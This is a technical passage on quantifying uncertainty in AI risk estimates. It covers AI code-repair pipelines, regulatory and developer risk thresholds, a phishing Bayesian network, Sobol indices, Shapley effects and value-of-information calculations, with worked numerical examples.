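The recommendation is reasonable in principle, but the survey is weak support for it. One respondent might answer 50% because they think the outcome is a matter of chance, and another because they think the problem is either easy or hopeless and nobody yet knows which. Research could help only in the second case, but the survey records the same answer for both. The distribution of answers shows how much respondents disagree, which may differ from how much there is to learn. There is also debate about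 whether a chain of steps is the right structure.

### When one AI system works on another's output

Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, studied software that repairs code automatically. One AI system detects vulnerable code, a second tries to fix it, and a detector then checks the result. The fixer can only repair what the first detector finds, so

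repair rate = fixer's success rate × detector's recall

where recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the detector finds. Mezzi and colleagues note that research on such tools usually reports the performance of each component as a single number and does not carry the uncertainty through to the whole pipeline.

Mezzi and colleagues collected 2,328 recall figures from 115 publications to see how much recall varies. The figures ranged from 0.07 to 1, with a mean of 0.74. To avoid assuming a particular distribution, they built a probability box from the minimum, maximum and mean. They applied it to AIBugHunter, a tool whose developers had tested the detector and the fixer separately and reported a success rate of 0.44 for the fixer. With uncertain recall, they found that the repair rate for the whole pipeline could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.47.

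The upper figure is slightly above 0.44, the highest repair rate the formula allows even with perfect recall. The difference is probably random variation, because the simulation covered only 879 code samples. The lower figure assumes that AIBugHunter's detector is as bad as the worst in the literature, although its developers reported a recall of 0.86. Multiplying that recall by 0.44 gives 0.38, which is already a better point estimate than 0.44.

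The probability box also contains more information than its two ends. If the recall has a mean of 0.74, the mean repair rate is 0.74 × 0.44, or about 0.33, whatever the distribution. Since recall cannot be above 1, the chance that it is as low as 0.07 is at most 0.26/0.93, or 28%; otherwise the mean would be below 0.74. The 0.33 is enough for a manager who wants to know how many repairs to expect, but a manager deciding whether the repaired software is safe to release needs to know how likely it is that the pipeline missed most of the vulnerabilities. For that decision, a worst case with a probability of up to 28% matters, and better evidence about this particular detector would be valuable.

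Mezzi and colleagues assume that the fixer never damages good code and that both detectors have the same recall, and they have not tested the method on a working pipeline. They note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance sets safety objectives for each AI subsystem, and they recommend that it also emphasise uncertainty in the system as a whole. The repair formula supports this recommendation, because even two accurate component figures can mislead until they are multiplied together.

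### Thresholds for AI risk

A regulator that limits a risk has to decide which number the limit applies to. The NRC compares mean values with its numerical guidelines when it reviews proposed changes to a nuclear plant. For a quantity with a long upper tail, more uncertainty around the same median means a higher mean, so comparing means gives operators a reason to reduce the uncertainty. But a risk whose mean is below the limit can still have a substantial chance of exceeding the limit. With a limit of $10 million a year, the risk in the three-factor model passes on its mean of $7.7 million but fails if the regulator wants 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, because the 95th percentile is $30 million.

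An exceedance limit needs both a level of harm and a maximum probability of reaching it. Rules for AI tend to leave out the maximum probability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law describes the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, but sets no numerical limit on its probability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of systemic risks. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution or a qualitative score.

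Developers' own thresholds have the same gap. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, compared the cyber thresholds in safety frameworks that companies had published by 2025. Most describe a capability. Microsoft's framework, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" to an attacker with low to medium skills. A few include numbers:

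- Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs.
- Meta's refers to vulnerabilities that would take human experts a month or more to find.
- xAI's framework defines a catastrophic event as one with over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

An early OpenAI framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later removed the figure.

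Jackson and colleagues object that words such as "meaningful" leave the threshold open to interpretation, and that a strict cut-off treats a model just below it as safe. They also criticise comparisons with earlier AI systems. If a new model counts as acceptable whenever it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can grow a lot without any model crossing a threshold. The numbers in the frameworks make the thresholds more precise but do not solve these problems. A tenfold cut in costs could lead to many more attacks or hardly any more, depending on what else limits attackers.

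### A Bayesian network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to estimate how likely a model is to cross a risk threshold. The final node might have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Analysts could then ask which capability, if it improved unexpectedly, would bring the risk closest to "intolerable".

Their example is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to steal information or gain access to a system. The network includes the AI system's command of language and the strength of email filters, and its final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. As evidence that could inform such a network, they cite a study in which people clicked on 54% of automated, personalised phishing messages, compared with 12% of traditional ones. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.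 They also cite a rise in the number of phishing attacks, from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The increase alone does not show how much AI contributed.

Jackson and colleagues present the network as an illustration and acknowledge several gaps. No standard method exists for turning an evaluation score into a probability for a node. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. Someone would have to keep reviewing the network's structure as attackers change their methods. Even a good estimate would not determine what level of risk is intolerable, which they regard as a question for society.

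Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks partly because each node has a probability distribution instead of a single score. But if the entries in the probability tables are exact, the network gives a single probability of crossing the threshold, with no indication of how well supported it is. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws the entries from experts' distributions would give that indication, but Jackson and colleagues treat simulation as an alternative that typically needs established historical data.

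If a phishing filter misses 2.75% of personalised messages and people click on 54% of those that get through, each message has about a 1.5% chance of being clicked. For 100 independent messages, the chance of at least one click is 78%. Suppose instead that the filter's miss rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%. The mean is still 2.75%, but the chance of at least one click is 24% in the first case and 94% in the second, which average 59%.

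If the company's limit is 70%, the company exceeds it when the calculation uses a fixed miss rate but not when it uses an uncertain one. The 59% is the right figure for a single bet on whether someone will click. But the company will be either well under its limit or well over it, depending on the filter, and testing the filter could show which.

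## Tracing the uncertainty in the result back to its sources

Attribution can mean explaining why a risk has changed or why the estimate of it is so uncertain, and the main factor can be different in each case. Suppose that, in the three-factor model, access to an AI system doubles the number of attempts, triples the success probability and raises the damage per success by half. Damage contributes least to this increase in risk. But if the analyst knows least about damage, it contributes most to the uncertainty. Someone who wants a more precise estimate should then start with damage, even though efforts to counter the AI system's effect should start with the success probability.

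### Explaining a change in risk

The three increases multiply the yearly loss by 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9, so the point estimate rises from $2 million to $18 million. Dividing the extra $16 million among the factors is awkward, because what each one adds depends on which others have already risen. Doubling the number of attempts adds $2 million if nothing else has changed, but $9 million if success probability and damage have already risen. The amounts each factor adds when it rises alone total $7 million, which is less than the $16 million to be divided, and the amounts each adds when it rises last total $27 million, which is more.

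The Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could change. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a team's output among its members. Three factors have six possible orders. Doubling the attempts adds $2 million in the two orders where it comes first, $9 million in the two where it comes last, and $6 million or $3 million in the other two, depending on which factor changed before it. The average is about $5.2 million. The same method attributes $7.7 million to success probability and $3.2 million to damage, and the three contributions add up to $16 million.

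*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) lists four conditions that only this division meets. The shares add up to the total. Two factors that add the same amount to every group of other factors get equal shares. A factor that never adds anything gets zero. If the total is the sum of two quantities, each factor's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

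For a product, the calculation is much simpler in logarithms. The logarithm of the loss is a sum, so each factor adds the same amount in every order, namely the logarithm of its own gain. The shares are then

- attempts: log 2 / log 9 ≈ 32%
- success probability: log 3 / log 9 = 50%
- damage: log 1.5 / log 9 ≈ 18%.

In dollars the shares are 32%, 48% and 20%, so the choice between dollars and logarithms hardly matters here. It matters more when some factors rise far more than others. If one factor rises a hundredfold and another doubles, the second gets 25% of the increase in dollars but only 13% in logarithms. Murray and colleagues use the logarithmic version for their cybercrime models, partly because the ordinary version can understate the contribution of a factor that is necessary for the harm.

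The amount a safeguard would save can differ from the share attributed to the factor it targets. Success probability accounts for about half of the increase by either method, but a safeguard that returned this probability to its old level would cut the loss from $18 million to $6 million, which removes three quarters of the increase.

### Changing one factor at a time

The division above treats the gains as exact. To attribute uncertainty, the analyst has to account for how far each factor could be from its best estimate. The simplest way is to move one factor from its 5th to its 95th percentile while holding the others at their medians.

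| Factor that varies | Yearly loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 0.9 to 4.6 |
| Success probability | 0.4 to 10.4 |
| Damage | 0.3 to 14.4 |

Analysts often plot such ranges in a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. The diagram is quick to make, and here it puts the factors in a sensible order. But even the longest bar ends at $14.4 million, while the 95th percentile of the loss is $30 million. The largest losses occur when several factors are high together, and varying one factor at a time leaves out those combinations.

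Sometimes nearly all of the effect comes from combinations of parameters. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, give the example of a disease whose probability depends on two medical tests. Raising the probability that just one test is positive barely changes the probability of disease (the slope is 0.015 for one test and 0.060 for the other), but raising both together increases it steeply.

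A slope of this kind, the change in the result per unit change in one input, is called a local sensitivity. Slopes are the usual tool for Bayesian networks, but they don't account for how uncertain each input is. In the safeguard example, the slopes of the probability of harm are 0.375 for a (the probability of a bypass), 0.2 for b (harm after a bypass) and 0.8 for c (harm when the safeguards hold). The parameter c has the largest slope but by far the smallest standard deviation, because the analyst has 38 observations bearing on c and only eight each for a and b. Multiplying each slope by the input's standard deviation gives 4.5 percentage points for a, 3.0 for b and 2.0 for c, so c contributes least to the uncertainty in the result.

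Reliability engineers use importance measures that share this limitation. The Birnbaum importance of a component is the probability of the top event if the component has failed, minus the probability if it works. This difference equals the slope. The Fussell–Vesely importance is the fraction of the risk that involves the component's failure. Engineers often calculate it as the fraction that would disappear if the component never failed.

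In the cooling system with two pumps and a shared power supply, the Birnbaum importance is almost 1 for the power supply and about 0.01 for each pump. The Fussell–Vesely importance is 91% for the power supply and 9% for each pump. The three percentages add up to 109% because making either pump perfect would prevent the same double failures. Both measures are much higher for the power supply, so it is the clear choice for someone deciding which component to make more reliable.

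The two importance measures don't show which probability the engineers are unsure of. Suppose decades of records have established the failure probability of the power supply, but the pumps are a new design whose failure probability is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018. The chance that both pumps fail is then 4 or 324 in a million, so the chance of losing cooling is about 0.0010 or 0.0013. All of this uncertainty comes from the pumps, although both measures rank them far below the power supply.

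### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, let all the inputs vary at once. They start from the law of total variance, which holds for any result Y and any input X:

variance of Y = variance of (mean of Y given X) + mean of (variance of Y given X)

To see what the two terms mean, imagine that the analyst learns the true value of X. The expected result moves to a new value, and the first term measures how much it could move. Some uncertainty remains, and the second term is its average size. The first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance that learning X would remove on average:

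first-order index of X = variance of (mean of Y given X) / variance of Y

In the three-factor model, the mean loss for a given number of attempts is that number times the means of the other two factors. Because this mean loss is proportional to the number of attempts, both have the same squared ratio of standard deviation to mean, 0.28. The squared ratio for the loss itself is 13.7, so the first-order index of attempts is 0.28/13.7, or 2%. The same calculation gives 13% (1.72/13.7) for success probability and 23% (3.22/13.7) for damage.

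These add up to only 38%, the same part of the variance that Latin hypercube sampling could remove from the sampling error. The other 62% comes from interactions. Multiplying out 1.28 × 2.72 × 4.22 − 1 gives one term for each factor and one for each combination of factors:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Attempts alone | 2.1% |
| Success alone | 12.5% |
| Damage alone | 23.5% |
| Attempts and success | 3.6% |
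| Attempts and damage | 6.7% |
| Success and damage | 40.3% |
| All three | 11.4% |

The largest part of the variance comes from the interaction between the success probability and the cost of each success. A high success probability adds much more to the loss in dollars when each success is expensive than when it is cheap.

The total Sobol index adds every interaction that involves a factor to the factor's own share. It is 24% for attempts, 68% for success and 82% for damage. Equivalently, it is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew everything except that factor:

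total index of X = mean of (variance of Y given all the other inputs) / variance of Y

The two indices support different decisions. Learning the exact number of attempts would reduce the variance by only 2% on average, so attempts are a poor place to begin research meant to reduce it. But a factor is safe to replace with a fixed number only when its total index is small, and the total index for attempts is 24%, the share of today's variance they would account for if success and damage became known.

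Interactions matter much less in the safeguard example. The probability of harm is linear in each parameter, so the mean result given one parameter is a straight line, and

first-order index = slope² × variance of the parameter / variance of the result

This gives 56% for a, 24% for b and 10% for c, leaving 9% for interactions. Squaring the earlier products of slope and standard deviation would give nearly the right shares.

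### Dividing the interactions

When inputs are independent, their first-order indices add up to at most 100% and their total indices to at least 100%. In the three-factor model, the sums are 38% and 173%. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) points out that this can make it hard to judge whether one input is more important than another.

The statistician Art Owen proposed using the Shapley value to solve this, and Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, named the resulting shares Shapley effects. The calculation is the same as for a change in risk, except that the "value" of a group of inputs is now the share of the variance that learning the whole group would remove. When the inputs are independent, this amounts to dividing each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For damage, that is

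23.5% + 6.7%/2 + 40.3%/2 + 11.4%/3 ≈ 51%

| Factor | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2% | 24% | 11% |
| Success probability | 13% | 68% | 38% |
| Damage | 23% | 82% | 51% |

With independent inputs, the Shapley effect always lies between the two Sobol indices. It is convenient for a chart, but its meaning is less direct than theirs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) notes that it does not quite identify the input most worth learning about, because it mixes an input's own effect with its share of the interactions. For example, learning the success probability exactly would remove 13% of the variance on average, not the 38% that a reader might expect from its Shapley effect.

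### Why the shares depend on the scale

In logarithms, the three-factor model is a sum and has no interactions. Each factor's first-order index, total index and Shapley effect therefore all equal its share of the log variance of 2.69, which is 9% for attempts, 37% for success probability and 54% for damage. Taking logarithms changes the measure of uncertainty but not the analyst's knowledge.

When losses are measured in dollars, their variance depends mostly on the largest ones, which occur when several factors are high at once, so interactions between factors account for a large share of it. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from $1 million to $10 million counts as much as one from $10 million to $100 million, so extreme losses have far less influence.

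By the law of total variance, learning the value of an input reduces the variance of the result on average, but when the result is skewed, a particular value can raise the variance in dollars. If the analyst settled one of the three unknowns by learning that each success costs $20 million, the standard deviation of the yearly loss would rise from $28 million to $59 million. The log variance would fall from 2.69 to 1.25 whatever the damage turned out to be.

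The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack method either works fairly well or hardly at all, so that the success probability is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.00002. On a log scale, success probability now accounts for 88% of the variance and damage for 11%. In dollars, damage still comes first, with a total index of 84% against 55% for success probability. Whether the method works changes the loss by a factor of 1,000, but when it hardly works, the loss is always close to zero dollars, which is not very far from the mean.

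Shares calculated in dollars are better for a decision-maker who will compare the loss with the price of a safeguard. Shares calculated on a logarithmic scale are better for someone who wants the risk's order of magnitude, but the logarithm is undefined when the loss is zero. If a company cares only about whether the loss exceeds $10 million, the analyst can instead attribute the variance of that yes-or-no outcome. In the three-factor model, its Shapley effects are 14% for attempts, 37% for success probability and 49% for damage. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) studies this kind of attribution for whether a system fails.

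### Estimating the indices by sampling

Few models have formulas for their Sobol indices, so analysts usually estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation. An obvious approach is to fix damage at one value, simulate the other factors many times to find the mean loss, and repeat this for many values of damage. That requires a loop inside a loop. A cheaper method, which statisticians call "pick-freeze", avoids the inner loop:

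1. Draw two independent sets of values for all the factors and calculate the loss for each set.
2. Make a third set that takes damage from the second set and the other factors from the first, and calculate its loss.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times.
4. The covariance between the second and third losses, divided by the variance of the loss, estimates the first-order index of damage.
5. Half the average squared difference between the first and third losses, divided by the same variance, estimates its total index.

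Step 4 works because the second and third losses have only damage in common, so any tendency to be high or low together must come from damage. In step 5, the first and third losses differ only in damage, so any difference between them must come from damage. Each additional factor needs one more mixed set. With 10,000 repetitions, computing all six indices of the three-factor model takes 50,000 runs.

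More complicated models can need far larger samples. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, say that each index usually requires between 10,000 and 100 million samples. Heavy tails also make the indices harder to estimate. In the three-factor model, the few very large losses that make the standard deviation hard to estimate also dominate the covariances. As a result, indices calculated from losses in dollars can vary a lot from one simulation to the next, while those calculated from the logarithms of losses are much more stable.

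Shapley effects take even more computation because their definition involves every group of inputs, and there are seven groups for three inputs and 1,023 for ten. Song and colleagues therefore proposed a Monte Carlo algorithm. One version adds the inputs in random orders and estimates how much variance each input explains when it is added. Iooss and Prieur follow Song and colleagues' advice to use only three model runs for each conditional variance. Each estimate is very rough, but the errors average out over many orders.

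If one run of the model takes hours, analysts can train a fast approximation, or metamodel, on a limited number of runs and sample from the metamodel instead. Iooss and Prieur tested this on a standard function with three inputs. A metamodel trained on 200 runs scored 0.98 on a measure of predictive accuracy whose maximum is 1, and it gave satisfactory Shapley effects. With 100 and 50 runs, the scores fell to 0.88 and 0.78, and the Shapley effects quickly became less precise. A metamodel that seems accurate enough to predict the result may therefore be too inaccurate to attribute the result's uncertainty to its sources.

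### When the factors are correlated

The earlier correlation of 0.5 between log success and log damage adds 1.2 to the log variance, and the Sobol indices do not divide this amount between the two factors. Formulas from Iooss and Prieur for sums of correlated bell curves give these shares of the log variance:

| Factor | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6% | 6% | 6% |
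| Success probability | 66% | 19% | 43% |
| Damage | 74% | 28% | 51% |

The first-order indices now add up to more than 100%, and the total indices add up to less. An analyst who learns the success probability also learns something about damage, so the success probability's first-order index is high. An analyst who already knows the damage has less left to learn about the success probability, so its total index is low. Both indices are valid for what they measure, but the total index is no longer the first-order index plus interactions.

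The Shapley effects still add up to 100%. Most of the extra 1.2 is split equally between success and damage, and a small adjustment moves their shares closer together. Owen and Prieur prefer Shapley effects to the main alternative, which divides the uncertainty into separate effects and interactions even when inputs are dependent. That method isn't available for correlated bell curves. It can also give an input negative importance, so an input that affects the result could rank below one that has no effect.

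Shapley effects can give a share of the uncertainty to an input that the formula does not use. Suppose the result depends only on damage, but the analyst also lists as an input a benchmark score that has a correlation of 0.8 with damage. For normally distributed inputs, Iooss and Prieur show that the unused input gets half the squared correlation, which here is 32%. This is reasonable if the share represents information, because the score does help to predict the result. But it would mislead someone who took the score for a cause and tried to reduce the risk by lowering it. The score's total index is zero, which shows that the formula does not use it.

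When inputs are correlated, an input's Shapley effect can also fall outside the range between its two Sobol indices. Iooss and Prieur give the example of X₁ + X₂X₃, where X₁ and X₃ are correlated. If all three inputs have variance 1 and the correlation is between about 0.65 and 0.77, the Shapley effect of X₃ is larger than both of its Sobol indices.

If the analyst knows where a correlation comes from, it is better to attribute the uncertainty to that source. In the version of the three-factor model with AI capability as a shared parent, the analyst can treat capability and the remaining uncertainty in each factor as separate, independent inputs. Capability then accounts for 62% of the log variance, the remaining uncertainty about damage for 19%, the remaining uncertainty about success for 13%, and attempts for 6%. Looking only at the Shapley effects, 43% for success and 51% for damage, could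 lead an analyst to plan two separate research projects, even though most of the uncertainty comes from capability.

### Comparing whole distributions

The economist Emanuele Borgonovo objects to relying on variance, because it is only one summary of a distribution. The measure in Borgonovo (2007), *A new uncertainty importance measure*, called delta, compares the whole distribution of the result before and after the analyst learns an input. If f(y) is the density of the result and f(y given X) is its density once X is known, then

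delta of X = ½ × mean over X of ∫ |f(y) − f(y given X)| dy

The integral is the area between the two curves, and half of it is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one curve into the other. Delta is 0 if the result does not depend on the input, and 1 for all the inputs taken together. In the three-factor model, delta is about 0.10 for attempts, 0.24 for success probability and 0.32 for damage, so learning the true damage would move about 32% of the probability on average.

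These numbers are the same whether the result is measured in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars. Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola (2012), in *Moment Independent Importance Measures*, prove that this holds for any rescaling that keeps the results in the same order. Delta can also detect effects that a first-order index misses. In the test function that Iooss and Prieur used, the third input multiplies a term whose average is zero, so learning that input does not change the mean result and its first-order index is zero. Delta is positive because learning the input does change the spread of the result.

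Borgonovo tested delta and the variance-based indices on that function and on an older risk assessment model. The two methods agreed about which inputs mattered least but ranked the most important ones differently. An analyst who only wants to discard unimportant inputs can probably use either method.

Delta's independence from the scale comes with two disadvantages. Its values are not shares of a total, and in the three-factor model they sum to 0.66. Delta also does not account for how far the probability moves, so shifting 1% of the probability from a loss of $1 million to a loss of $2 million counts as much as shifting it to $1 billion. The Sobol indices depend on large losses, which may be an advantage for a decision-maker who worries mainly about catastrophic ones.

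None of these measures accounts for the choice the decision-maker faces. A factor can contribute most of the uncertainty in the result even if none of its plausible values would change the best decision, so value-of-information methods start from the decision instead.

### Exact indices for Bayesian networks

Sampling is not always necessary in a Bayesian network. The 2024 method of Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli turns each uncertain table entry into an extra parent node whose state is the value of the entry. In the safeguard example, the bypass node gets a new parent for a, and the harm node gets new parents for b and c. Uncertainty about the parameters then becomes uncertainty about nodes, which standard Bayesian network algorithms can process.

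The difficulty is the size of the tables. If each new parent can take 100 values between 0 and 1, the table for harm grows from 4 numbers to 40,000. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli avoid this with a tensor train, which represents a large table as a chain of small ones. The compression works well because each new parent affects only one row of the original table.

The algorithm then joins two copies of the enlarged network at the parameters of interest. To find the first-order index of b, it makes the copies share b but gives each its own a and c. This is the exact counterpart of the pick-freeze method, in which two losses share one factor, but the algorithm sums over all possible values instead of drawing them at random.

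The main test used a network that Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli built from 30,985 responses to a European survey about the COVID-19 pandemic. The network has 15 nodes and 588 parameters. They treated 55 of the parameters as uncertain and asked which ones most affected the probability that a respondent expected serious economic consequences for their country. One node had 18 uncertain entries, so its full table would have needed millions of numbers. After compression, the whole network needed 12,783 numbers.

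They also applied the method to seven networks from earlier work, repeating each analysis for five randomly chosen outcomes. The eight networks had between 11 and 70 nodes and between 183 and 3,741 parameters, of which the method treated about 7 to 76 as uncertain. The average time per network ranged from 0.35 to 13.4 seconds and was under a second for half of them. Interactions were mostly modest, and the largest gap between a parameter's total and first-order indices was 0.15, in a medical network called hepar2.

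Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli report that the Sobol indices ranked the survey parameters very differently from the slopes. The rank correlation with the slopes was 0.507 for the first-order indices and 0.461 for the total indices. The parameter with the second-largest slope, 0.168, had Sobol indices of about 0.0001. They conclude that analysing one parameter at a time overestimates the importance of most table entries.

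The first of these correlations is hard to accept. The probability of an outcome is linear in each table entry, so an entry's first-order index is its squared slope times its variance, divided by the variance of the result. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli treated the uncertain entries as independent and gave them all the same variance, 0.02, so the first-order indices should rank the entries in exactly the same order as the slopes, with a correlation of 1. According to their text, the top parameter had a slope of 0.207 and Sobol indices about three times as large, or roughly 0.6. A parameter with a slope of 0.168 should then have a first-order index of about 0.4, not 0.0001.

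The distributions may be part of the explanation. A Beta distribution with a mean of 0.021 and a variance of 0.02 puts about 98% of its weight very close to 0 and most of the rest very close to 1, which a grid of values may represent badly. It is also a strange way to describe uncertainty about a small probability. Some results may also be mislabeled, since the text and the main table list different parameters as the most influential.

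The rankings can still differ for good reasons. The total index depends on how much the slope varies with the other parameters, so an entry with a small slope at the best estimates can have a large total index. In practice, the variances will also differ between entries, which moved c from first place to last in the safeguard example. Slopes alone are therefore a weak guide to uncertainty, although the correlation of 0.507 is not good evidence of how weak they are.

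Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli's related 2021 method identifies which observation would be most informative about an outcome. One example was a 24-node network for assessing damage to concrete beams, with 16 observable features, such as the position and width of cracks, that have about 43 million possible combinations. The algorithm computed all the indices in under three seconds, whereas they estimate that a simulation with a million samples would have taken about five hours. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the same kind of index to study survey answers from Germany.

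Observations in a network often depend on each other, and the 2021 method allows for this. In an artificial 40-node network, one node had a first-order index of 0.154 and a total index of 0.014. When Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli removed the dependence between the inputs, both indices were 0.042. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would have underestimated the first-order index, which measures how much can be learned about the outcome from that node, by nearly three quarters.

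The 2024 method for parameters is more restricted, allowing only one uncertain entry per row of a table, because entries in the same row cannot vary independently. This does not limit nodes with two states, where one entry determines the other. For a node with more states, such as a risk level of "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable", the analyst must choose one entry and let the others adjust in proportion. The resulting index leaves out uncertainty about how the remaining probability is split among the other levels. An index for the whole row would include this uncertainty, since separate rows can still be independent of each other.

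## Deciding which uncertainty is worth reducing

A study helps a decision-maker only if some possible finding would change the decision, so the largest source of variance is not always the one to study.

Suppose a company can afford one of two equally expensive safeguards. One halves the number of attempts. The other cuts the damage per successful attempt by 10% or 80%, with equal probability. In the three-factor model, the first saves half of the mean loss, or $3.8 million a year, and the second saves 45% on average, or $3.5 million, so the company chooses the first. Attempts, success probability and damage cause all the uncertainty in the loss that remains under the first safeguard, but learning them would not change the choice because both savings are proportional to the same loss. Learning how well the second safeguard works is worth about $1.2 million a year, because there is a 50% chance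 that the company would switch and save another $2.3 million.

### Three measures of the value of information

Let C(d) be the cost of option d, including any loss that remains. Without more information, a decision-maker who wants to keep the average cost low picks the option with the lowest mean cost. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average saving from learning every uncertain input before choosing:

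EVPI = min over d of E[C(d)] − E[min over d of C(d)]

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the average saving from learning one input, X, while the others stay uncertain:

EVPPI of X = min over d of E[C(d)] − mean over X of (min over d of E[C(d) given X])

Real studies rarely reveal an input exactly. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) replaces X with the data that a particular study might produce:

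EVSI = min over d of E[C(d)] − mean over data of (min over d of E[C(d) given data])

*Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) sets out all three measures for models drawn as networks and traces the ideas to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer. A study that bears only on X cannot be worth more than the EVPPI of X, which cannot exceed the EVPI. The EVPI is therefore an upper limit on how much to pay for research, as *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015) notes.

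### A safeguard that costs $5 million

The safeguard from the three-factor model costs $5 million a year and prevents the whole loss. The company buys it because the mean loss is $7.7 million. If the company knew the true long-run loss, it would skip the safeguard whenever the loss was below $5 million. There is a 71% chance of this, and the loss in those cases averages $1.5 million, so skipping the safeguard saves $3.5 million on average. The EVPI is therefore 0.71 × $3.5 million, or about $2.5 million a year.

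If the company learned only the damage per success, it would multiply that figure by the mean number of successes, 113 × 0.0165 = 1.87 a year. It would skip the safeguard if each success cost less than $2.7 million, and there is a 60% chance of this. The mean loss in those cases is $2.2 million, so skipping the safeguard saves $2.8 million on average. The EVPPI of damage is therefore about 0.6 × $2.8 million, or $1.7 million. The same calculation gives an EVPPI of $1.3 million for success probability and $0.3 million for attempts.

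These values are per year. If the company would stick with its choice for five years, learning the damage could be worth up to $8.4 million, minus any losses while it waits for the study.

The values depend heavily on the price of the safeguard:

| Price ($ million) | All three factors | Damage | Success probability | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
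| 7.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

Information is worth most when the price equals the mean loss, because buying and not buying the safeguard are then equally good on average. At $1 million the safeguard is so cheap that few findings would change the company's decision to buy it. The uncertainty about the loss, the Sobol indices and the Shapley effects are the same in every row. Damage ranks first throughout. Attempts account for 11% of the variance at every price, but studying them would be worth a lot at $7.7 million and almost nothing at $1 million or $30 million.

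If the safeguard's price is $5 million, the values of learning each of the three factors separately total $3.3 million, more than the $2.5 million value of learning all three together. The separate values overlap because low damage or a low success probability is often enough on its own to show that the safeguard is a waste of money, and the company can only cancel it once. Learning the success probability is worth $1.3 million on its own, but only $0.7 million if the company already knows the damage.

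If the safeguard costs $1 million, the values of learning each factor separately add up to $0.07 million, less than half the $0.19 million value of learning all three together. The company would skip such a cheap safeguard only if the loss were very low, which usually requires more than one factor to be low. An analyst who valued each factor separately might therefore reject every study, even though a programme covering all three could be worth its cost.

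### Calculating the values by simulation

Most models have no formula for the mean cost given one input, so analysts use a nested simulation. For damage, it works like this:

1. Draw a value for damage.
2. Keeping it fixed, draw the other factors many times and average the cost of each option.
3. Record the lower of the two averages.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for many values of damage, and average the recorded costs.
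5. Subtract this average from the lowest mean cost without the information.

Using too few draws in step 2 overstates the value of information, because step 3 picks the option with the lowest estimated cost, even when that estimate is low by chance. With a single inner draw, the estimated EVPPI of attempts would be $2.5 million instead of $0.3 million, because each draw would then reveal the whole loss.

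The extra loop also slows convergence. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) shows that if the analyst splits the computing budget C equally between the loops, the error shrinks only in proportion to C^(−1/4). Halving the error then takes sixteen times as many runs, compared with four for an ordinary simulation. A better split helps, but the error still shrinks more slowly than in an ordinary simulation.

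Regression avoids the inner loop. The analyst samples all the inputs jointly, calculates every option's cost, and fits a smooth curve to each one to estimate the mean cost at each level of damage. Strong and colleagues introduced this method in 2014 for choices between a few options, and Jackson, Presanis and colleagues extended it to models used only to estimate a quantity.

In their own example, they estimated the prevalence of HIV among men who have sex with men in London by combining several surveys, registers and expert judgements. They had no options to compare, so they used the squared error of the estimate as the loss. The EVPPI of an input then equals the expected reduction in variance from learning its value, which is its first-order Sobol index times the variance of the result. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) recommends the same approach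 for models of health impacts. Ranking inputs by variance is therefore correct if the aim is a precise estimate, but it can mislead when the estimate will be used to make a decision.

### What a few tests are worth

The safeguard example shows how to value an imperfect study. Suppose harm costs $10 million and complete protection costs $1.2 million. The probability of harm is 10%, so the expected loss is $1 million and the owner declines the protection. The owner would buy it if the mean probability of a bypass, now 0.20, rose above 0.253.

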